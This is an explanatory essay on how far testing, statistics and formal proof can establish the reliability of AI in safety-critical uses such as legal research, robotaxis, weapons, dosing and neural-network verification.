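*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on 202 questions. These products retrieve real documents before answering, which should prevent many fabrications. Depending on the product, between 17% and 33% of answers still contained a hallucination, meaning that they misstated the law or cited a source that did not support them. The figure for GPT-4 without retrieval was 43%. The researchers chose many of the questions to expose weaknesses, so these are not error rates for everyday legal work, and the products have probably changed since 2024.

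Some of these errors were failures of reasoning. A tool might find the right judgment but misread what the court decided, or rely on a decision that a higher court had overturned.

Court cases invented by AI are simple factual errors. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of such cases, which contained several hundred by the end of 2025. The list shows that the problem is widespread, but it cannot be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed.

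### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's overall crash rates are the strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading of these cases. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driving without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. It estimates that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on comparable roads, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

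Cummings had reached a much less favourable conclusion from data for December 2021 to November 2023. According to Land Line, she estimated that Waymo had about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 224 for average human drivers and nearly 1,400 for drivers for services such as Uber. Cruise and Zoox had rates as high as 3,000 and 4,000. She judged Waymo "at best" equal to the ride-service drivers, but considered the comparison scientifically invalid because the self-driving fleets had covered so few miles.

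Whether self-driving cars look safer than human drivers can depend on which crashes are counted. Goodall describes an early study of Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, which had 3.2 crashes per million miles serious enough to report to the police. The human rate was 1.9 counting only crashes that the police had recorded, which made Google's cars look worse, but 4.2 with an estimate of unrecorded crashes added, which made them look better. Neither comparison was reliable, because Google's cars had only four such crashes.

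Kusano and colleagues had data from far more miles and focused on injuries, so their comparison is much stronger evidence about Waymo's service. But they worked for Waymo, and their result depends on how they adjusted the figures for human drivers to account for location and under-reporting. The number of miles needed to support a claim about the rarest crashes is a separate statistical question.

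In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings also objects that no car today is truly self-driving, because they all rely on remote operators. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in the streets and waited for those operators. The low injury rate therefore cannot be credited entirely to the software's reasoning, because the service's staff and choice of roads also contribute to it.

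Many crashes also provide little evidence about the self-driving car. In the federal data that Espeland presents, the other vehicle hit the self-driving car in about 95% of crashes in which a vehicle was reversing. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a driver who cut off a Waymo car and then backed into it twice. The insurers' research institute IIHS cautions that the Cruise collision and a fatal Uber crash in 2018 may not be representative of self-driving cars.

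A robotaxi service can be safer than human drivers on average and still make mistakes that an attentive human would not. The average may matter most when deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it does not support the strong form of the claim that good training data is enough, because a system can make invalid inferences that rarely cause harm and still have a low injury rate.

### Generative AI in weapons

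In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings draws on this record to propose a moratorium on using generative AI to control or guide any weapon. The moratorium would last until researchers could reliably predict hallucinations and developers had access to real-world test facilities. She would apply the same restriction to safety-critical systems in general.

Her argument begins with the uncertainty of combat, where a wrong judgement can kill. Generative models add to that uncertainty because they produce false outputs that nobody can yet predict. Robotaxi companies rely partly on remote operators to deal with their cars' mistakes, but weapons act too fast for this. Under time pressure, operators also tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it.

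In 2026 Cummings recommended rigorously testing AI in weapons rather than banning it outright. She argues that a general ban would be impractical because weapons can use the same technology as household devices and commercial aircraft. This recommendation covers all AI, whereas the 2025 proposal concerns generative AI, which the 2026 paper still calls highly unsuitable for weapons. In September 2026 she told Physics Today that there had "never been a worse idea" than letting large language models control weapons.

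Cummings raises the best objection to her own proposed moratorium. Developers discovered how common phantom braking was only after they had put cars on the road. If nobody may use generative AI in a real weapon, its hidden faults may never come to light, and the moratorium's conditions may never be met. She proposes building physical test ranges, where developers can test systems under realistic conditions without endangering the public. This would expose many faults, but an enemy can create situations that a range's designers did not foresee.

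Some of her supporting evidence is weak or dated. She cites GPT-4's success rate of roughly 12% in planning tasks, but GPT-4 is several generations old. By her own account, self-driving cars did not yet contain generative AI, so their crashes are evidence about language models only by analogy. She also says neural networks give different outputs each time they run on the same input, but a trained network normally computes a fixed function. A chatbot's answers vary mainly because its developers have it choose at random among likely next words. Switching off that random choice would make errors more repeatable but not necessarily rarer.

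Current models are much more capable than earlier ones, but they still make false statements that are hard to predict, and weapon operators have little time to catch them. This is a good reason for a moratorium on using them to control weapons until tests under realistic conditions show otherwise.

### What field records can establish about causes

Field records are good at showing that a kind of failure exists. According to Cummings, developers had anticipated missed detections and planning mistakes, but the two largest groups of crashes appeared only after deployment.

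The short crash reports that companies file with regulators seldom contain the data needed to find the cause. In the Cruise case, Exponent had the car's camera images, speeds and tracking data. To confirm a false detection, an investigator would need similar data to check which object the car had registered and whether the cameras showed anything there.

The records also depend on what companies disclose. By the morning after the collision, Cruise's leaders knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but they did not say so when they briefed regulators. They meant for regulators to see it in a video, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

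Even a complete crash log would not show whether better training data would have prevented the failure. Checking that requires retraining the system on better data, which usually only the developer can do. Outsiders can count failures and test the finished system, and they need more tests to rule out rarer failures.

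## How much testing can establish about rare failures

Chambers suggested certifying safety-critical models partly by their anomaly-free hours in a simulator, but did not say how many hours would be enough. Statisticians can calculate the number once someone specifies how rare the failures must be.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a hospital checks the dosing model on n prescriptions, drawn at random from those it will meet in service, and finds no errors. Let p be the unknown probability that the model gets a prescription wrong. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make such a record unlikely, so the tester rules out every value of p that would produce it less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

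(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system gives n correct doses in independent trials, with no errors, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 3/n. The bound is 1% after 300 correct doses and 0.1% after 3,000. The true probability may be far lower, or zero, but these trials cannot establish that. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs over 50% more trials in total, with no further errors, to make the same claim.

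Even a perfect score on the 43 FrontierMath problems would leave an upper bound of about 7% on the error rate for similar problems. One miss would raise the bound to about 11%.

### A billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. If failures occur at a constant rate, t hours without one give an upper bound on that rate of about 3/t per hour. Some safety-critical systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. To demonstrate this by testing alone, engineers would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one unit. Ten thousand units running in parallel would take about 34 years.

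The original argument is about conventional software. Requirements for failure probabilities below one in a billion per hour or cycle prompted Littlewood and Strigini to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), according to their later paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). In the 1993 paper, they examined several kinds of evidence besides testing, including good engineering practice and models of a system's structure. They found that combining the evidence raises the reliability engineers can justify, but not far enough.

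Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in 1993, and also considered redundant programs. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But to confirm independence, a tester would have to look for joint failures that rare, which brings back the original problem.

Road deaths are more frequent than this, but still too rare for a short test. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years. Waymo's published crash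 rates are based on 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of that distance.

Testing can show that a system meets a more modest target. If a shutdown system must work at least 999 times out of 1,000 when the plant needs it, 3,000 trials without a failure are enough, and engineers can run that many.

### The conditions behind the bound

Trials must resemble the conditions in which the system will operate. Testing a system on three thousand prescriptions from an adult ward does not show how it will handle prescriptions for infants. Trials must also differ enough from one another, since a thousand successive video frames of one empty road count as little more than one trial. Developers often set aside part of a data set for testing, but Adelard warns that such tests cannot reveal gaps that the training and test parts share. The number of trials is also limited because, for most learned components,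 a person must supply the right answer or review the output to recognise a failure.

The system must also stay the same for its test results to remain valid. Tests are run on one set of parameter values, and retraining replaces those values. According to Adelard, changing just the order of the training examples can alter the model significantly. When engineers change a conventional program, by contrast, they can often trace which parts the change affects and concentrate their tests there. The US Department of Defense's guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems (2025) lists rapid configuration changes among the factors that make it hard to generalise from particular tests.

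In Frueh (2025), *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich recommends detecting situations that are new to a system, collecting data on them, and then retraining and revalidating it. This should remove failures, but each retraining restarts the count of failure-free trials. If RAND's hypothetical fleet were updated monthly, it would cover less than 2 million miles between updates. A developer could still rely on the old evidence by showing that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, but showing this also takes evidence.

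### Inputs between the tests

Testers of ordinary software can go beyond 3/n by reasoning from tested inputs to untested ones. If they have read a program that multiplies a weight by 30, and have seen it work at 20 and 30 kg, they can safely conclude that it works at 25 kg. Adelard argues that this step is unsafe for learned components, because their output is often a badly behaved function of the input, like g in the dosing example. It concludes that unless testers can reason about the inputs in between, they would have to try every possible input to show that no faults remain.

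Testing every possible image is infeasible. The number of possible grey pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 24,000 digits. An input that a system handles correctly can also be very close to one that it gets wrong. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a US expert committee, shows a picture of a school bus altered too slightly for people to notice. An image-recognition network called AlexNet classified the altered picture as an ostrich.

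Adelard's argument is weaker when there are few inputs. A dosing model that accepts weights from 2 to 100 kg in steps of 0.1 kg has only 981 possible inputs, and a tester can try them all. The argument also doesn't affect the 3/n bound, because random sampling works however the faults are scattered. But testers do lose the means of doing better than 3/n. They could recover it by proving a limit on how much the output can change between neighbouring inputs, but that requires analysing the network itself.

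### Adding prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how its developers built it and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference combines this prior evidence with test results. Its usual form requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability research, the assessor states only one or two beliefs and then assumes the least favourable probabilities that agree with them.

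Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any tests, that the dosing model errs at most once in 100,000 prescriptions. She wants to be 95% sure that it errs at most once in 10,000. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the error rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 10,000. After n correct doses, the probability that the model meets her target is

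0.9·(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.9·(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.1·(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ]

This gives a 95% probability that the model meets the target after about 8,300 trials. The 3/n rule needs 30,000 trials for 95% confidence, which is not a probability that the model meets the target. If the assessor starts out only 50% sure, she needs about 32,700 trials, which is more than the 3/n rule needs.

Even with a strong prior belief, an assessor cannot realistically run enough tests to confirm that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. An assessor who was 90% sure that the failure rate was below one in 10 billion hours would still need about 830 million failure-free hours to become 95% sure that it was below one in a billion hours.

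Supporters of certifying data could offer their certificate as prior evidence, but they would have to show that models trained on data of that standard usually achieve such low failure rates. The experiments with clean logic puzzles and mazes give little reason to expect this. Developers of conventional software get some prior confidence from following established standards, which help them remove faults at each stage of development. Adelard expects less benefit for most learned components, because their developers cannot trace the intended behaviour into the trained model.

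### Simulated and targeted tests

Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. Ten thousand simulators running at 100 times real speed would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But the resulting bound applies to the simulated world. As Adelard notes, even the most detailed simulations simplify or approximate, and running more of them does not correct an error they all share.

Testers can also focus on the cases where failure is most likely or most harmful. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) consider it infeasible to test every real-world situation and look for ways to limit the test data while still covering the critical inputs.

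The dosing model is wrong for every infant under 5 kg, and these infants account for one prescription in a thousand. A random sample of 3,000 prescriptions has a 5% chance of including none of them, whereas a tester who picks such infants finds the fault at once. After a repair, 3,000 correct doses for these infants would put an upper bound of 0.1% on their error rate, and of one in a million on their contribution to the overall error rate. This takes far fewer tests than random sampling would, but it works only for groups that someone has thought to test and whose share of prescriptions is known.

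### Separate estimates for separate conditions

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose dividing a system's operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keeping a separate Bayesian estimate for each. Some of the evidence can come from shadow mode, in which a component processes real inputs in the field while its outputs control nothing. If the component has succeeded r times and failed s times in a situation, and nothing else is known, its estimated chance of success there is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

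The researchers applied this to an object detector tested on road images. Across all conditions, the detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22, which gives an estimate of (5 + 1)/(22 + 2), or 25%. These 22 cases were less than 0.1% of the total, so they barely affected the overall figure.

Separate estimates also show where there is too little evidence. Even if the detector had found all 22 people in the fog, the upper bound on its miss rate would have been about 13%. The data contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The formula estimates a success rate of 33% for that situation, but this figure comes largely from the formula's starting assumption. Engineers could collect more data on foggy nights or keep the system off the road in fog.

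The method does not reduce the number of trials needed, and dividing the trials among situations leaves fewer for each. Ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 situations, most of which would have few trials or none. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They add that their method counts a missed pedestrian nearby the same as one far away and half hidden, gives old observations full weight even if performance has since changed, and cannot account for conditions that nobody has defined.

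### Performance without guarantees

The National Academies committee notes that the best computer vision algorithm it cites classifies 97.0% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, while a common baseline for safety-critical systems is 99.9999999%. It concludes that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

The comparison is loose, because a system can mislabel one picture without failing as a whole. A car that misreads one video frame may read the next one correctly. The committee supports its conclusion better elsewhere in the study, where it argues that learned components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, and that the mathematical guarantees for their error rates depend on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

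The committee still sees a place for machine learning in safety-critical systems. It wants engineers to design systems that meet the target even though their learned components cannot, for example by adding radar and laser sensors to cameras. It also wants components to report their uncertainty reliably in each case, so that a car could slow down when uncertainty is high, but this is still a research goal. Adelard advises against relying on AI models' confidence scores in operation, because there is little evidence that the scores match the probability of being right.

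In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a policy report for the New Lines Institute, Carchidi (2026) argues that higher test scores have not brought performance guarantees. He also sees no sign that current research on language models is heading towards the reliability that safety-critical work requires. One of his examples is Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard problems but only 23.6% of those that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved them all.

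Those scores are from 2024, so we can infer little from them about current models. But Carchidi's point about guarantees does not depend on them, since even a perfect score would only put an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. His pessimism about the direction of research is harder to defend. If failure rates keep falling, more uses will become acceptable without a guarantee, wherever the rest of the system can tolerate the remaining failures.

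Carchidi recommends that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned networks with explicit rules or logic. He accepts that purely rule-based programs work only within narrow, well-defined domains. Within such a domain, the planning program Fast Downward can guarantee that its plans work without relying on a test score. It builds plans only from permitted moves and stops when they reach the goal, so any plan it returns will work if the program is correct and the problem description is accurate.

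## Checking reasoning and networks by formal proof

Formal proof can provide the kind of guarantee that Fast Downward gives for its plans, and it can do so for mathematics, software and, within limits, neural networks. A proof starts from a formal specification, which is a requirement written in a mathematical language that a program can check.

Engineers can prove that a single output is right, for example that one calculated dose follows from the prescription rules. They need a new proof for every output, but the size and opacity of the model make no difference. A different kind of proof shows that a network has some property for every input in a region, for example that it never gives a child under 10 kg more than 300 mg a day. This covers inputs that nobody has tried, but it requires analysing the network's parameters.

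### From a sentence to a checked proof

In the earlier problem, the goal was to find the largest C for which a² + b² ≥ C·ab holds for all positive a and b. A model that tries a = b = 1 and answers 2 is right, but its argument is invalid. A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, would reject this argument. Lean is one of the best-known proof assistants.

Someone must first translate the claim into that language. The claim has two halves: C = 2 works for every pair of positive numbers, and no larger C does. The first half looks like this in Lean's notation:

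∀ a b : ℝ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2

The statement reads "for all real numbers a and b, if a is positive and b is positive, then 2ab is at most a² + b²". A language model can now propose a proof. The trial at a = b = 1 settles only the second half of the claim. A proof of the first half can start from (a − b)² ≥ 0, expand the square and add 2ab to both sides.

Lean's kernel makes the final check. It is a small program that accepts a proof only if a fixed set of rules permits every step. The language model and any search tools around it only make suggestions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. Lean's kernel is longer than that but still tiny beside a language model. Experts can scrutinise a program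 of this size, and once they have, nobody needs to understand the proof or the model that found it to trust the proof.

The validity of a checked proof therefore does not depend on the training data. A model trained on false theorems would produce many invalid proofs, but a checker without faults would reject them. Better data still help the model find more proofs and find them sooner. A hospital that relied only on checked proofs would not need to certify the training data to trust the proofs' steps.

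Reviewers would still have to check the premises. If a clerk enters the wrong patient weight, a proof assistant will confirm the wrong dose. Reviewers also need to check which assumptions a proof uses, because anything follows from contradictory assumptions.

### Errors in the translation

The kernel checks the formal statement, which may not be the one people intended. Suppose the translator of the inequality writes "for some positive a and b" where the problem has "for all". The mistranslated claim is true for C = 3, because a = 1 and b = 3 give 10 ≥ 9. A model could prove it, the kernel would accept the proof, and a careless reader would conclude that the answer to the original problem is at least 3.

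A mathematician can catch this by reading one line, however long the proof is. But a translation of a hospital's prescribing policy or a country's traffic law would run to hundreds of lines and contain many terms, such as "reasonable", that have no exact meaning.

Dalrymple and colleagues hope to automate translation. In their plan, one language model turns statements from the mathematical literature into formal ones, and another tries to prove them. If a formal statement is provable, and is as useful for proving other things as its informal counterpart, the system treats it as a correct translation and trains on it. This should remove many errors, since a garbled statement is usually either false or useless. But the version with "for some" is very easy to prove, so provability alone would not expose the error. Passing both tests is evidence that a translation is right, but the kernel does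 not guarantee it.

### Checking a chatbot against written rules

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Automated Reasoning checks, which apply logic to everyday text by comparing a language model's answers with a company's own rules. In the example from AWS's *Prove It, Part 1*, a lender's chatbot tells a customer that he qualifies for a conventional mortgage with an 8% down payment, although the lender requires 20%.

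The service has translated the lender's policy into logic beforehand. If d is the down payment in per cent, the relevant rule is

qualifies → d ≥ 20

and the chatbot's answer becomes "qualifies, and d = 8". An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions or shows that there are none, then examines the rule and the answer together. No values can satisfy both, because 8 is less than 20. The service reports the rule that the answer broke and suggests the right figure, so that the chatbot can rewrite its answer before the customer sees it.

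AWS contrasts this with the statistical claims of machine learning, saying that a proof "either exists or it does not". That is true of the solver, but the lender's policy and the chatbot's answer must first be translated from ordinary language, which can introduce errors. If the policy waives the 20% requirement for some customers and the translation omits that exception, the service will reject correct answers. If the customer wrote about an interest rate of 8% and the translation records it as the down payment, the solver will apply valid logic to the wrong number. *Prove It* does not report how often such errors occur, and a buyer would need that figure, preferably from someone other than the vendor.

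An answer can also be consistent with the rules without following from them. For example, an invented statement about the lender's opening hours does not contradict a policy on down payments. For questions that the rules fully cover, the check should still be much stronger than the judgment of a learned checker, which is a trained model used to judge another model's reasoning or output.

### Programs with proofs

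Formal proof suits software better than conversation, because a program already has an exact meaning. In verified code generation, a model writes a program and a proof that it meets a specification, and a checker accepts or rejects the proof. If the checker accepts it, engineers can use the program without needing to know what code the model trained on.

AWS says its Nitro Isolation Engine is the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, and reports about 260,000 lines of machine-checked proofs for it. A hypervisor lets several customers' programs share one physical computer, and this one has to keep each customer's data separate. People can trust the proofs without reading every line, but someone has to read the statement that defines "isolation". AWS does not say that a language model wrote the proofs.

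An engineer might specify that a dosing program must never return a daily dose above 3,000 mg. A program that always returns 0 mg meets this specification, and so does one that gives every infant 2,900 mg. The specification "return 30 times the weight, for weights from 2 to 100 kg" excludes both, but it is almost the same as the program, which is common in simple tasks. Proof helps most when the requirement is much shorter than the code, as with a program that must sort a list or keep two customers' data separate.

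Dalrymple and colleagues suggest translating old programs from the language C into Rust, a task for which the specification already exists. The new program must behave identically to the old one, and engineers can add that it must lack certain kinds of security hole. In 2024 researchers could do this only for some simple programs. Any mistake in the old program's calculations would count as correct behaviour. A proof about code also assumes that the hardware works as described, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses of the chips.

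### Proving a property of a whole network

A controller in a car makes many decisions a second, usually too fast to prove each one correct, so engineers prefer to prove a property of the network once, before it enters service. Proof can also justify trusting a learned component on inputs that fall between the tested ones, which testing alone does not.

Suppose a tester finds that the dosing network is correct at 24 kg (720 mg) and at 25 kg (750 mg), and a verifier proves that its output never changes by more than 40 mg per kilogram. At 24.5 kg the output must then be within 20 mg of both figures, which puts it between 730 and 740 mg, and the right dose is 735 mg. If tests showed that the network was correct at every whole kilogram, the same reasoning would limit its error to less than 9 mg at every weight in between. The function g, which agreed with the right doses at 10, 20 and 30 kg, would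 fail the verifier's check because it rises by 70 mg per kilogram at 10 kg.

To prove such limits, a verifier has to follow a whole range of inputs through the network. Most networks consist of additions, multiplications by fixed numbers, and a simple function applied to each intermediate result. A common choice for that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A very small network of this kind is

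y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

The simplest method replaces each number with an interval. If x lies in [−1, 1], then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1], so the method bounds their sum y by [0, 2]. The true range of y is only [0, 1], because the two terms are never both positive, but interval arithmetic treats them as if they could vary independently. The interval [0, 2] therefore cannot prove a specification such as y ≤ 1.5, even though it is true.

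Splitting the input at 0 solves this. For x in [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) swap roles, and y again lies in [0, 1]. The two cases cover every input, so this proves y ≤ 1.5.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the x and gives y ≤ 1. The leading verifiers carry linear bounds like these through the network and split only where the bounds are still too loose.

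Splitting into cases makes verification slow. Each ReLU whose input might be positive or negative gives two cases, so 50 such ReLUs can produce up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. A good verifier discards most of these in large groups, but it isn't guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, an input for which the property fails. An incomplete verifier may stop without an answer. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but incomplete, as the example with y ≤ 1.5 shows.

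Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each question consisted of a network, a region of inputs, a property of the output and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182.

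The table shows its results on six of the tasks.

| Task | Parameters in the network | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image recognition, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
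| Image recognition (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image recognition (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

One entrant, SuperSimple, uses an incomplete method. It looks for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds, without splitting the problem into smaller cases. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. Across the main track, it settled 1,551 questions, a little under half of the total.

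α,β-CROWN took a few seconds per ACAS Xu question in most of the listed cases, so engineers could rerun the questions after every retraining, which would be impractical with a long series of statistical tests.

Galois, a software verification company, says in an undated article, *Formal methods + AI*, that most of these methods work only on relatively small networks. The result for VGG16 shows that size alone is no longer the obstacle. α,β-CROWN proved everything asked about this network of 138 million parameters but left open more than a third of the questions about the tiny transformers. The questions were not equally hard, though, because some of those about VGG16 allowed only a single pixel to change, whereas the researchers who set the transformer questions had removed the easy ones. VGG16 also has only about a tenth as many parameters as phi-1, itself a small language model, and none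 of the networks whose sizes the competition report lists is a general language model.

Even a complete verifier can run out of time. In one test on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It could not decide 5% of 60,000 images within that limit, and 14% for the worst of the six networks. That network classified 85% of its test images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 60%.

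### Whether the verifiers are right

A claimed proof about a network is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Network verifiers are large, fast programs that run on graphics processors, unlike Lean's small kernel. Ladner and colleagues penalised eight of the 13 tools for wrong results or missing counterexamples. The winning tool had one penalty, while another had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late programming error.

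The competition can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. It has no equally direct check for a "proved" verdict, and catches a false one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the small transformers, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's result may be correct, but the set contained few counterexamples because its designers had filtered them out, and they warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT received ten penalties on other tasks.

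Another entrant, SobolBox, gives the verdict "proved" after sampling inputs and searching for the worst output. Its developer calls these verdicts high-confidence but unsound. They are test results rather than proofs, and the competition accepted 204 of them as correct.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, and received no penalties. This is impressive evidence of what a language model can program, but it does not prove that Vibecheck is sound. Here the model's reasoning does matter to the result, because no small trusted program checks the 1,947 properties that Vibecheck declared proved.

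Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to require every verifier to supply a proof that a separate program can check. It would then no longer matter where the verifier came from, just as it doesn't matter where a Lean proof came from. Even then, a network could in principle violate a property that holds for its idealised version, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while computers round. In 2026 the organisers tightened their rules for accepting counterexamples, because the old allowance for rounding could in principle have let two contradictory answers both count as correct.

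### Specifying what a camera should see

The aerospace company Collins could write down real requirements for the network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts. For example, when certain measurements change in one direction, the estimate must not move the wrong way. Image recognition has no comparable requirements. Galois illustrates the problem by asking which relationship between pixel values makes a picture show a stop sign and not a tree.

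Most of the image questions in the competition avoid the problem by testing whether the network's classification of a particular picture stays the same when every pixel changes by a small amount, such as 1/255 of the brightness range. This property, called local robustness, is exact and worth proving, as shown by the altered picture of a school bus that AlexNet classified as an ostrich. But a picture of the bus in fog or from another angle differs from the original by far more than that. A stable classification can also be wrong, and the two small transformers misclassify about 40% of ordinary test images. The specification is once again a list of labelled examples, extended only to small pixel changes around each one, so the proof doesn't cover situations missing from the data.

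One option is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of the perception component. Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but "the car never touches an obstacle in its lane" is fairly precise. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s, needs half a second to react and brakes at 8 m/s². It covers 10 m before braking and 25 m while braking, so its detector must report any stationary obstacle at least 35 m ahead. Mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian at 50 m does no harm. This requirement covers the errors that can kill, and is much weaker than requiring the detector to recognise everything correctly.

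It is still hard to prove that the detector meets this requirement, because "any obstacle at 35 m" has to be turned into a set of possible images. Two tasks in the competition use a trained image generator for this. In one of them, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. The generator draws the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading and from two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, so a verifier has to deal with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 properties tested on this system and disproved the other.

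The proofs cover every image that the generator can draw within the chosen limits. If the generator never learned to draw reflections on a wet taxiway, the proofs give no assurance about wet taxiways. The generator is itself a learned component, so which images the proofs cover still depends on its training data.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes building whole AI systems around proofs of this kind. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. The lead author, David Dalrymple, worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which started its Safeguarded AI programme to develop the idea.

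The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not. For a machine that makes DNA to order, the world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the specification would forbid sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen. The verifier would have to show for each order that the risk stays below a set limit.

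Unlike certification of the training data, the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't restrict how developers produce the AI system at its centre. The system may be an opaque network trained on poor data, provided that the verifier can establish that the system or each output is safe.

The paper grades verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Ad hoc testing is level 1 and standardised testing is level 2. The paper sets level 8 as the minimum for a strong guarantee. From that level up, testers can at least calculate how much of the space of possibilities remains untested. The paper is a research agenda, and most of its examples, such as household robots and a system for stabilising the climate, were only plans when it was published.

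### Objections and replies

A proof can be correct even if any part of the proposal that connects the mathematics to the world is wrong. Specifications are the most obvious weak point, because people leave things out. For example, a household robot specified never to strike anyone could still lock someone in a burning kitchen. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is a vague concept and that simple substitutes for it tend to fail once a capable system optimises for them. They reply that nearly every approach to AI safety has to specify what the system should do, and so faces the same difficulty. They also expect AI systems to help by criticising draft specifications and finding cases where two drafts conflict.

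The first reply is fair as a comparison between research programmes, but it doesn't help a certifier decide whether a particular specification is complete enough. The suggestion about finding disagreements is more practical. An engineer choosing between "the dose never exceeds 3,000 mg" and "the dose is 30 times the weight" would learn a lot from seeing that the first allows an infant to be given 2,900 mg and the second doesn't. But comparing two drafts will not reveal a danger that both omit.

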